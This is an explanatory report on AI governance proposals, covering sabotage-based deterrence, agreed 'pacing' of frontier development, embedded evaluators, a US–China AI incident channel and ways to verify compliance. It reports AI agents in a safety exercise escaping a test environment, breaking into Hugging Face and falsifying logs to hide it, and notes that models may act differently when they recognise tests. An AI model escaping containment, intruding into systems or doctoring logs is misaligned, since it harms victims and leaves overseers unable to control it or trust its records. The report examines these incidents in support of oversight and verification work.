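Deterrence would not need a long treaty negotiation, but it would still depend on detection, since a state cannot sabotage a project it has not found. Hendrycks and colleagues say satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, but this is plausible only for the largest ones. As with MIRI's halt, the most capable undetected project could decide the outcome. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, because a country that can show its data centre is harmless has less reason to fear an attack.

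The main drawback of deterrence is a higher risk of war. A false alarm in a treaty regime usually leads to questions or an inspection, whereas under deterrence it could lead to an attack on a harmless data centre. If each act of sabotage had a 2% chance of starting a war, ten of them would carry an 18% chance. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and develop better cyberweapons so that they do not have to use missiles.

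*Against racing to AGI* adds that deterrence works only if governments share certain beliefs, above all that pressing ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation. If cyberattacks could not do enough damage, governments would be more tempted to use force. Progress in chips and algorithms would probably make the arrangement temporary. But the paper notes that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation, so rejecting deterrence does not by itself make war less likely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which two of the MIRI draft's authors wrote, is somewhat more hopeful. It argues that stability requires each side to be able to see enough of the other's projects and to sabotage them, and that governments could improve both abilities.

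MIRI's draft also risks war, because it ultimately permits an attack. It has more steps before that point and clearer rules about what would provoke an attack. But a nuclear-armed state might not accept an airstrike on its territory just because it had signed a clause permitting one. Scher and colleagues describe creating a single superintelligence as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. By that measure, an attack makes sense only if it lowers the chance of superintelligence by more than it raises the chance of nuclear war.

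They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for Protective Actions. But those strikes left inspectors unable to verify Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Bombing a data centre could similarly fail to remove the danger if someone had already copied the model.

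## An agreed slowdown: counting the time gained

MIRI's draft treaty would forbid everyone from building superintelligence. In 2026, people inside the AI companies began asking for a milder approach they call "pacing," in which AI development would continue, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. This kind of agreement could still work despite some cheating, because a violation would usually erase only part of the time gained.

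### The proposals and the replies

On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces better ones. In its extreme form, full recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor without human involvement. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). They wanted the means to slow down but did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. OpenAI endorsed the letter but expected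 the need for pacing to arise "at some point in the future", according to a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said the industry might have to slow down to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

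*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

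Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also backed the call. But he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would delay misuse by customers but do little about accidents inside the companies, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

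The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed an agenda for US–Chinese talks that month. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists five results to aim for:

- a hotline for urgent AI safety concerns
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
- a working group on testing and restrictions
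- a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on aligning and controlling AI
- a statement by both presidents.

None of these would slow anything by itself, but the definition and the working group could prepare the way for an agreement that did.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has accepted a slowdown. President Trump refused one, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". When Reuters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about Amodei's essay, a spokesman said that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The China analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the spokesman was replying to Amodei's framing and took no position on any particular mechanism.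 President Xi had earlier called for AI to remain "always under human control", but the summit later in September produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and no agreement to slow down.

### Time gained and time used

A pacing agreement succeeds to the extent that it delays dangerous capabilities and people use the delay to make them safer. A rough measure of its success is the time gained multiplied by the share of that time spent on useful safety work.

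Suppose a dangerous level of capability is two years away at the normal speed of progress. If both countries slow to half speed for two years, they make one year's worth of progress. They then return to normal speed and reach the dangerous level after three years instead of two, so the agreement gains a year. The table compares this with less orderly outcomes. The shares of time used well are assumptions.

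| What happens | First arrival at the dangerous level | Time gained | Share used well | Useful time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement but waste most of the time | 3 years | 12 months | 10% | 1.2 months |
| Both keep the agreement and use the time well | 3 years | 12 months | 80% | 9.6 months |
| One secretly runs at 70% speed | 2.6 years | 7.2 months | 80% | 5.8 months |
| One quits after a year and returns to full speed | 2.5 years | 6 months | 80% | 4.8 months |

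The agreement that one side secretly breaks produces almost five times as much useful time as the one that both sides honor while wasting the time it gains them. Inspectors who reported only on compliance would wrongly rank the second agreement higher.

The third row optimistically assumes that the cheating country's project benefits from the safety work, although a team hiding from inspectors might neglect it. Publishing the research, as the Center for American Progress suggests, would make the results available even to a cheater. The think tank argues that the United States could gain from publishing even if China did not do the same, since Chinese models might become safer.

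Progress may also speed up once the agreement ends. If companies kept buying chips during the slowdown and afterwards advanced at one and a half times normal speed, an agreement that everyone fully kept would gain 8 months instead of 12.

Amodei thinks researchers could use the time productively now but could not have done so in 2023, when people first proposed a pause. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could not study those problems in them. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists the four uses he sees for the time: better day-to-day operations such as monitoring and secure test environments, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and testing. Progress on these is hard to measure. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic says it has moved dozens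 of technical staff to safety and security work and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Those figures measure effort, and the security repairs in particular show little about whether anyone could control a much more capable model.

### From 14 days to a year

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) added proposals for US law. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself and has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

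Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short and thinks companies should stop altogether. He supposes that self-improving AI systems might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Both totals are upper limits, because researchers could continue with the previous model during each wait. If they worked half as fast with that model as with the new one, the longer waits would gain only six to nine months.

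Outsiders cannot yet check even the delay that Anthropic has announced. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts. It accepts that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic also mentioned a delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The company went public on 19 November. Its commercial motives had drawn suspicion since June, when Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that an earlier appeal for a slowdown came days after the company reportedly filed to sell shares. A commercial motive makes independent checks more important, even though it does not make the proposal wrong.

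### How large a lead a cheater would gain

The most worrying result of a secret violation may be the cheater's lead over its rival. In the example where both countries agree to run at half speed for two years, the compliant country makes 1.0 years of normal progress, while the one secretly running at 70% makes 1.4. The cheater therefore leads by 0.4 years, or nearly five months, of normal progress.

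Whether five months is decisive depends partly on how far ahead one country is at the start. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's claim that leading US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States began six months ahead, cheating by China would shrink the American lead to about five weeks, while cheating by the United States would extend it to about 11 months. If the initial lead were only three months, Chinese cheating would put China almost two months ahead.

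On Amodei's figures, American companies have at times held a lead of more than five months without gaining lasting dominance, which suggests that a lead of this size is not decisive today. It could become decisive if AI systems greatly accelerate research, because the country with better AI would then progress faster. Suppose each year's worth of progress increases the speed of research by 50% of its starting speed, and the two countries still run at 50% and 70% of what their own AI would allow. The cheater's lead after two years would be almost nine months. If the increase were 100% instead, the lead would be about 16 months.

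Monitors could limit the damage without being especially quick. In the simple case, the lead grows by 2.4 months for each year of cheating. With the 10% monthly chance of discovery assumed earlier for hidden data centres, monitors would have a 92% chance of noticing the violation within two years. If the cheating ended on discovery, it would last about nine months on average and produce a lead of less than two months. Under MIRI's halt, by contrast, nine months of undetected work by the wrong project might be fatal.

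But running at 70% instead of 50% may be harder to notice than a hidden data centre, because a country could do it in declared buildings, with permitted chips and its usual staff. A government might also mistake a lucky discovery by its rival for cheating and speed up in response.

### What inspectors would check

No one can directly measure the speed of AI progress, so an agreement would have to limit something that affects it. The crudest option is to limit the electricity available to data centres. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests that the United States and China cap the gigawatts of new data centres each may build, since self-improving AI would need enormous additional capacity. Large construction sites are easy to see, but a cap on new data centres would leave companies free to change how they use existing ones. A company that raised the share of its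 computing devoted to AI research from 20% to 40% would double its research computing without building anything.

Inspectors would therefore also need to know what the chips were doing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by an engineering firm that develops verification equipment, gives three examples of claims a pacing agreement might require a country to prove:

- A group of chips is only running finished models and is not training new ones.
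- The model on those chips is a particular one that has passed agreed tests.
- A training run is following the agreed code and data.

The first claim would not be enough to control automated research. An AI system that writes code or designs experiments is a finished model in use, so the operator of a data centre full of automated researchers could truthfully report that it was training nothing. The second claim would help inspectors enforce a waiting period by letting them check whether a company had started using a new model too soon. They would still have to distinguish forbidden research from exempt safety work, which often uses the same models and methods.

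Amodo is testing equipment that samples network traffic and repeats parts of a computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The rack is far smaller than the data centres an agreement would cover. Another company, Lucid Computing, has set up H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack, and the team will publish failures as well as successes.

Amodei prefers limits based on what models can do. At a capability checkpoint, a developer whose model had reached a defined level could not advance or deploy it without first showing that it had certain safety properties. This approach targets the danger more directly than a limit on computing does, and better algorithms would not make it obsolete. But Amodei has not proposed specific levels, and a developer could withhold a model from testing. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so an unsafe model could pass even if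 its developer was honest.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment. Evaluators have often seen a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

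Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to keeping its pledge. In mid-October it gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. The six cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need permission to publish.

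OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four pilots on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for success) and that the research company Goodfire will analyse models during training.

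These evaluators will work under tighter limits. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to and can withhold information for security or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz is right, because employees do not normally need approval to talk to their colleagues.

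### What a foreign government could learn

An evaluator with good access could tell the Chinese government whether an American company was following its stated training and safety practices, and might also confirm that the company had observed a waiting period. But the evaluator could not show that the United States had accounted for all its computing or had no hidden data centre. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, would not see a rival company's work or a secret military project.

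Chinese officials would also have reason to doubt the evaluators, because the companies choose them and most of what an evaluator sees is confidential. The officials would receive a redacted public report and could not inspect the evidence behind it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly what limits it worked under. That would at least help foreign readers judge how far to trust a favourable report.

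Washington would learn less from China. Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the rules give independent evaluators no continuing role inside a company during development. A reciprocal agreement would need Chinese evaluators whom Americans trusted, or joint teams in both countries. Such teams could be limited to answering a short list of agreed questions, such as whether a company had used a model for research before its waiting period ended. This would fit Daley's principle of keeping evidence of compliance separate from other secrets.

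In September, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV demanded that the United States first show that any rules bind its own companies, including through third-party audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met this condition. That is generous, because the evidence it cites includes a secret federal system for controlling releases and an Illinois law that will not require audits until 2028. Detailed public reports from evaluators would be more convincing evidence.

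### Letting others catch up

Bessent's objection is strong when a country slows down alone. If the United States went to half speed for two years while China did not, it would lose a year of progress relative to China, enough to erase a lead of six to 12 months. A six-week delay would erase much less, about a quarter of a six-month lead or an eighth of a 12-month one.

Companies within a single country face the same problem. Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, shortly before Anthropic announced that it was holding back releases. Amodei therefore wants the law to bind every leading developer. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, replies that this would let the largest companies write the rules, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the regulators.

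If the United States and China both kept to an agreed slowdown, the gap between them would stay the same. Amodei would combine pacing with export controls on AI chips and measures against copying American models, to protect the United States if China cheated. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and believes its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

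These protections also make an agreement less attractive to China. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the competitive effects of Amodei's plan along with its safety benefits. CCTV's other condition was that the two countries separate real security threats from technological competition, and Amodei's plan deliberately combines them. The Center for American Progress thinks China might still want a deal, because the Communist Party probably fears an uncontrolled American model more than a Chinese one. If that fear weren't enough, Washington could offer to relax some chip controls in return for verified pacing, but the extra chips would make a hidden Chinese project easier to run.

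## The US–China incident channel of 2026: cooperation without verification

In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, an arrangement both presidents have accepted. Neither government accepted the calls to pace AI development, a much larger step. Declared training runs, a slowdown and a halt are still only proposals.

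### What the two governments agreed

The talks began at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models from criminals and terrorists, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. He doubted they would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead. Beijing announced a government dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit, but Washington did not at first issue a matching statement, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted.

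On 20 September Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes the system as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

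President Trump did not want the summit to produce AI rules. On 24 September he wrote that AI would be a big topic with President Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

The two governments described the outcome in nearly the same terms. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry called them the "China-US AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Both said the dialogue would cover risks and benefits and that the next exchange would take place by or in November. China's account of the presidents' meeting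 added that AI must stay under human control.

The announcement left out details that a channel would need to be usable. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other.

### What the Shenzhen meeting added

On 10 November Bessent outlined his plans for the dialogue, in which the two countries would exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release and for preserving human control, and create the direct channel for serious incidents. He did not say whether the channel was already working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

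Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presented the result as an agreement, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" appears to come from Trump alone. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimal guardrails. Asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to HuffPost Greece (2026), which drew on Reuters.

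The Chinese version was vaguer. In the Xinhua report carried by Global Times (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the report does not mention guardrails. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared after the meeting.

Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what they would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. His statement was still a change from September, when he had wanted to leave AI alone.

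The rivalry continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing objected. At the press conference where he announced the guardrails, Trump repeated that whoever wins the technology wins. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), concluded that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. As of early December, neither government appears to have defined the guardrails or announced that the channel is open.

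### Why this is a confidence-building measure

War on the Rocks classifies the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting what either side may do. Both countries can train any model they like, and neither can inspect the other. Of the five steps in a full verification regime, the channel has at most the declaration, and even that is voluntary. The channel succeeds if it prevents an accident from turning into a crisis. It can't be judged by the share of violations it catches, because it sets no limits to violate.

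The Cold War offers some evidence that such measures can help. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculation. In 1987 they added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to computer security incidents. President Obama used this system in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the US election.

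But states can easily abandon voluntary measures. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing military information under the Vienna Document, a European military transparency agreement. War on the Rocks argues that such a break with expected behaviour can itself be an early warning, although the other governments may lose their source of information when they most need it.

### Signs that the channel works

Washington and Beijing already have a hotline and a telephone link between their defence ministries. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* finds that these older channels have gaps in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. For example, they may connect presidents who don't know what an AI agent is doing, while the engineers who do know may have no one to call.

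IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The group would also review incidents afterwards. In a VOA article, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. These proposals suggest five signs that outsiders could look for.

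| Sign of success | Source of the idea | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A shared definition of an incident | Investor Stephen Wu, in The Straits Times | Both governments publish the same definition, with examples |
| Named contacts | Wu, and IAPS on lead agencies | Each side names an office and answers test calls |
| Companies' duty to report | Triolo, in VOA | Both countries have a binding rule with a deadline |
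| Short time from discovery to notice | Logogram on speed | Joint exercises with published times |
| Use in a real case | The Cold War record in War on the Rocks | Both governments confirm a notice and review it afterwards |

The first three are the easiest to check and could be in place within months. The last is the most convincing, but outsiders may not see it because governments often keep such messages secret. If nobody uses the channel, that might also be because no serious incident has occurred.

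Any definition of an AI incident will leave something out. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents are either accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, or deliberate attacks that use AI. War on the Rocks reports that in spring 2026 a false intelligence report written by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China. An error by an AI system in ordinary use does not fit easily into either category, but it is the kind of misunderstanding a hotline should clear up.

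The time allowed for a notice also depends on the incident. A 2024 Lawfare proposal for an AI hotline describes two hypothetical cases. In one, a US military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. In the other, an AI system from a third country gathers money on stock markets and tries to enter systems linked to critical infrastructure. The two governments might have only minutes to act in the second case, so a 24-hour reporting deadline for companies would be useless, though it could have helped in the break-in at Hugging Face.

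### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters, as summarised by VOA. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and Fortune date the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

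Both companies are American, so Washington might have had no reason to notify Beijing. In a hypothetical version of the incident, the same agents break into a similar Chinese platform on the same dates.

Whether the United States would have reported the break-in depends on what counts as a reportable incident. Triolo thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to websites in either country is a likely trigger, and this case would clearly qualify. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, the United States might not have reported it. A useful notice would have named the company, the systems its agents had entered and the data or passwords they had taken, and confirmed whether the agents had stopped.

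The earliest possible date for such a notice was 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents. With a 24-hour reporting rule, Beijing would have heard by 21 July. That looks prompt when counted from the developer's discovery of the cause, but it is eight days after the attack ended and five days after the victim made it public. During those five days, Chinese investigators might have traced the attack to American computers while US officials knew nothing about it.

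The channel therefore has to carry questions as well as notices. If Beijing had asked on 16 July whether an American AI system was involved, Washington could have told its leading companies to check their agents immediately. Exercises should measure both the time from the victim's first question to a confirmed answer and the time from the developer's discovery to its notice.

A prompt notice would still not prove that the attack was an accident, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted by *The Straits Times*, Christopher LaRoche writes that a hotline would be a step in the right direction, but that it is unclear how either government could assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

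If Chinese officials initially put the chance of a deliberate attack at 20%, a bare denial should leave it at 20%, because they would hear the same denial whether or not the attack was deliberate. If an innocent government could supply convincing records 90% of the time and a guilty one could fake them only 25% of the time, receiving the records should lower the estimate to about 6%. If a guilty government could fake them 80% of the time, the estimate would fall only to about 18%.

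OpenAI's agents had falsified logs, so records that the agents could alter would be poor evidence. A complete list of the systems they had entered would be more convincing, because a deliberate attacker would lose its access by handing one over. Records of the agents' reasoning could also help. The evaluator METR examined OpenAI's agents and reported on 26 August that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the exercise was scored. But this finding came more than six weeks after the attack, and Chinese officials might not trust an American organisation. They would probably want their own experts to see the records, which would expose some of OpenAI's methods.

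For a notice to help, the company also has to detect the incident and tell its government, that government has to pass the news on, and the other government has to believe it. If each of these four steps had an 80% chance of success, all four would succeed only 41% of the time.

### A first step or a substitute

The channel does not reduce most of the dangers of advanced AI. It does not slow development, reveal hidden data centres or require anyone to test a model. A company could lose control of a system inside its own buildings without either government having to tell the other. Other countries are not part of the arrangement, even though Australia has already reported that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

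These gaps are tolerable in a first step, mainly because neither country has to give up a capability or admit inspectors. A government that reports honestly therefore loses little if its rival does not. Both governments also benefit from an accurate explanation when a real accident happens. The gaps would stop being tolerable if either government treated the channel as proof that the other was developing AI safely, since a lack of reports could mean either that nothing had happened or that an incident had gone unreported.

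Sisson, a supporter of the channel, told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

Critics fear that a modest agreement lets leaders look active while avoiding real limits. Jeffrey Prescott, in the Carnegie Endowment commentary *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, warned that people may remember the summit as "a fatal blunder" in which governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action. The Center for American Progress had hoped the September meeting would start to give AI control time to catch up, but a hotline does not do that. War on the Rocks favours such measures but concedes that negotiating them can become an end in itself.

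Neither government was offering real limits on AI in 2026, so the critics' charge that the channel replaced them is hard to sustain. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The 1963 hotline did not prevent limits either, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty that year. But they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and Washington and Beijing have no comparable negotiation on AI. The critics' worry will therefore become more serious if the two governments hold this dialogue for years without discussing any limit.

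### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues for a dialogue that does not aim at binding limits, though he regards binding agreements as a bonus. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would keep developing AI and reduce the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. Contact between them would help both build safer systems and show each what the other was doing about safety.

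The most useful exchange would be about testing models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Methods for testing an ability can also help someone build it, so Sheehan would share a technique only if it improved safety far more than capability. For example, he would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. China could in turn share its experience with registering and testing models.

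Sheehan does not expect the two governments to trust each other. If Chinese officials claim to take a risk seriously, detailed discussion can show whether they understand it and have worked on safeguards. He admits that this does not guarantee they will act. Americans also learn more from these discussions about the officials who attend than about a company or military laboratory that never takes part.

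Sheehan also rejects trading chips for safety concessions, because a country that made them half-heartedly would not do good safety work. This argument is persuasive for research, where motivation matters and outsiders struggle to judge quality, but less so for limits that inspectors can check. A country can keep a training run below a threshold without agreeing with the reason for it. Sheehan accepts that his approach might not be enough and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. They could do so only if someone had already developed ways to check stronger commitments.

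### From shared goals to checkable claims

A group of Chinese and Western researchers has begun to examine that problem. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, discusses how to turn the goals of AI governance into concrete claims that another country could check.

Both governments can endorse the goal that "AI must be kept under human control" because neither can be caught breaking it. A checkable version would have to specify a system, a condition and a period. For example, a company might claim that between two dates none of its agents in a particular test environment could reach the internet. Other governments could look for evidence against this claim, though it covers only a small part of what human control means.

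Shih and colleagues distinguish three complementary approaches to checking such claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Methods that others have proposed illustrate how the three might work together to check the claim about internet access.

- For **oversight**, evaluators inside the company could inspect the test environment and question the staff who run it.
- For **proof**, the company could regularly give a foreign government a short code calculated from its network records, as Harack and colleagues suggest for training runs, and later show that the records had not changed.
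- For **infrastructure**, devices on the network that both countries had examined could record the traffic themselves.

Each method makes up for a weakness in the others. Evaluators can notice an unexpected route to the internet but may miss what happens at night. The codes reveal very little but cannot show that the original records were true. Network devices could supply more reliable records, but both governments would have to trust the hardware. Shih and colleagues stress that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. They hope the two countries can do this work in ways both trust.

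Such records would also make the incident channel more useful. If an American company had deposited a code calculated from its logs every hour before a break-in, Chinese investigators could later confirm that nobody had rewritten those logs to make the break-in look like an accident. The logs would have to come from equipment that the agents could not control, because a code calculated from an already falsified log would only show that the log had not changed since.

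## How a tolerable level of risk can be justified

Trustworthy records can help two governments agree on what happened, but not on how much risk to accept when the records are inadequate. Regulators of factories and nuclear power stations have had to decide and write down how much risk is tolerable, sometimes as a number.

### Britain's three regions

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station, recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public could tolerate. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People accept a risk if they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate a risk if they live with it to secure certain benefits, trust that someone is controlling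 it properly, and still want it reduced where possible.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applies this idea to workplace and industrial hazards in general and sorts them into three regions. Its figures are guidelines for an individual's annual risk of death.

| Region | Yearly chance of death | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity has to become safer or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
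| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The operator has to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable and review it regularly |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The regulator usually asks for nothing more |

The limit is stricter for the public because other people impose the risk on them. For comparison, HSE puts the yearly risk from five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend at about 1 in 100, and from lightning at 1 in 10 million.

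"As low as reasonably practicable" means that an operator may refuse a further precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents. Suppose a safety barrier costs £150,000 and would prevent injuries valued at £100,000. The barrier would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under the British rule the operator would probably have to install it.

HSE has a separate limit for large accidents. It considers the risk intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is estimated to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. The figure goes back to the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk they posed to people living nearby, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. The limit therefore began as a political decision about one particular place, and HSE warns that it may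 not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

These limits "rarely bite", as HSE puts it, because most industries keep risks far below them. In 1999–2000 about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, compared with a limit of 1 in 1,000. Regulators mostly check whether companies follow good practice, and they may also act on risks well below the limits. Gas accidents killed about 1 person in 1.5 million each year, but HSE still pursued landlords who skipped safety checks, because those landlords were endangering tenants to save money.

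The framework combines three criteria that regulators sometimes use alone. The equity criterion gives everyone a right to some minimum protection and sets the upper limit on risk, but regulators who rely only on it may plan for unrealistic worst cases. The utility criterion compares costs with benefits and guides most decisions below that limit, but it doesn't set an upper limit itself. The technology criterion requires the best available controls, which, taken literally, would mean making furniture factories as clean as factories that produce medicines.

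### The American safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares nuclear risk with the risks people already face. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. If that person has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in some other accident each year, the reactor may add at most a 1 in 2 million chance. The same limit applies to the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation, relative to the risk from all other causes.

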